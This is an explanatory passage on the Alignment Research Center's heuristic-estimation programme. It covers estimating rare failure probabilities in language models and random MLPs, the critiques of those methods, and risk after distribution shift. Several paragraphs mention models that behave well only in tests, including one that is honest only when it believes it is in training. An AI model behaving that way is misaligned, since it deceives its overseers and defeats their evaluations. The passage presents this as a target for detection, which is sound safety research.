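Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to consider the typical effect of errors instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on this idea for several years. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value.

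Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable guess for their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

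The estimator treats quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are connected, which makes it possible to estimate very small probabilities. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

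A proof stays valid whatever else we learn, but a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong because an argument is missing, and we can't tell from the estimate that it is missing. In the example, if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

People don't have to understand the explanation, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation of about this length that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimator has to work from the network's structure. If a network returns 1 on 100 inputs and the estimator has no structural reason for this, it may not extrapolate to other inputs. ARC hopes that this rule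 will help with models that behave well only in tests.

The approach is promising for opaque regions. The random table from the earlier example has a million entries, each yes or no. Given only the explanation that the answers come from such a table, the estimator could put the share of yes answers at 50%, typically with an error of about 0.05 percentage points. If yes were the harmful answer, a developer would know how often the model does harm without knowing on which inputs. Wu and Hilton make a similar point about SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. We can easily estimate how often a chosen output occurs, even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

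### What researchers have built by 2026

The first tests on language models concerned low-probability estimation, or estimating how often a model produces an output too rare for random tests to find. Wu and Hilton tested three transformers, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of artificial text. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens, each of which the model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

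Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. A second type of method works from the model's activations. Its best version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 activations into about four billion artificial ones. Both types did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

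Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticize both methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. The pairing method treats the two parts as independent, although they are only uncorrelated, and in practice it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Wu and Hilton also adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

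Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method was more accurate than the pairing method on two of the three models and about equal on the third. But when they penalized underestimates heavily, the pairing method could score better. A safety case should probably prefer a method that errs toward overestimates.

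ARC's main result so far concerns much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. The method starts with a summary of the input distribution, such as its means and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes that summary. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, and with the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

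The method was especially good at rare events. With the computation needed to take 5,695 samples, its typical error was below 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. Taking that many samples would almost certainly miss such an event.

However, these networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing, and their inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its goal to a proof by induction and calls this result part of the "base case". The missing step is training, where anything dangerous would arise. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to help train small networks to imitate others, but this was slightly less efficient than the usual method.

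### Doubts about ARC's plan

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants and doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director estimates that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network.

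There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. Christiano and colleagues studied one natural way to require that an estimator's errors be unpredictable. They proved that computing a linear estimator that meets this requirement is #P-hard even for a fairly simple problem about correlated random variables, so almost certainly no fast method exists.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were like this, analyzing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record a network's structure as it forms during training. This might work for the developer, but an outside reviewer with only the finished weights couldn't do it.

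### Estimates after a shift

Even a perfect estimator would need a description of the inputs. As the ARC overview notes, no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships. Someone has to measure that, and ARC has spent little time on how to combine such measurements with its estimates. ARC's plan could still make changes in inputs easier to handle. If the developer can describe the new inputs, it can recalculate the risk without waiting for failures. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An estimator that captured this reason for its honesty could predict that the model will be less honest in deployment.

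A very low failure rate can also stay low after a shift that nobody foresaw. The earlier bound on disagreement after a shift applies to failures too. If some kinds of input became up to a million times as common and no new kinds appeared, a failure rate of one in a million could rise to 100%, but a rate of $10^{-18}$ could rise only to $10^{-12}$. This is a good reason to estimate probabilities far too low to observe in tests.

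Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution wide enough to include everything the model might receive in deployment, even if most of it is extremely unlikely. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident on meaningless text. This might reveal a model that behaves well only in tests, but attacks remain difficult to rule out. If prompts are 20 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular attack has a probability of about $10^{-94}$. An estimated failure rate of $10^{-20}$ could be exactly right and still leave about $10^{74}$ prompts that cause a catastrophe every time someone sends them.
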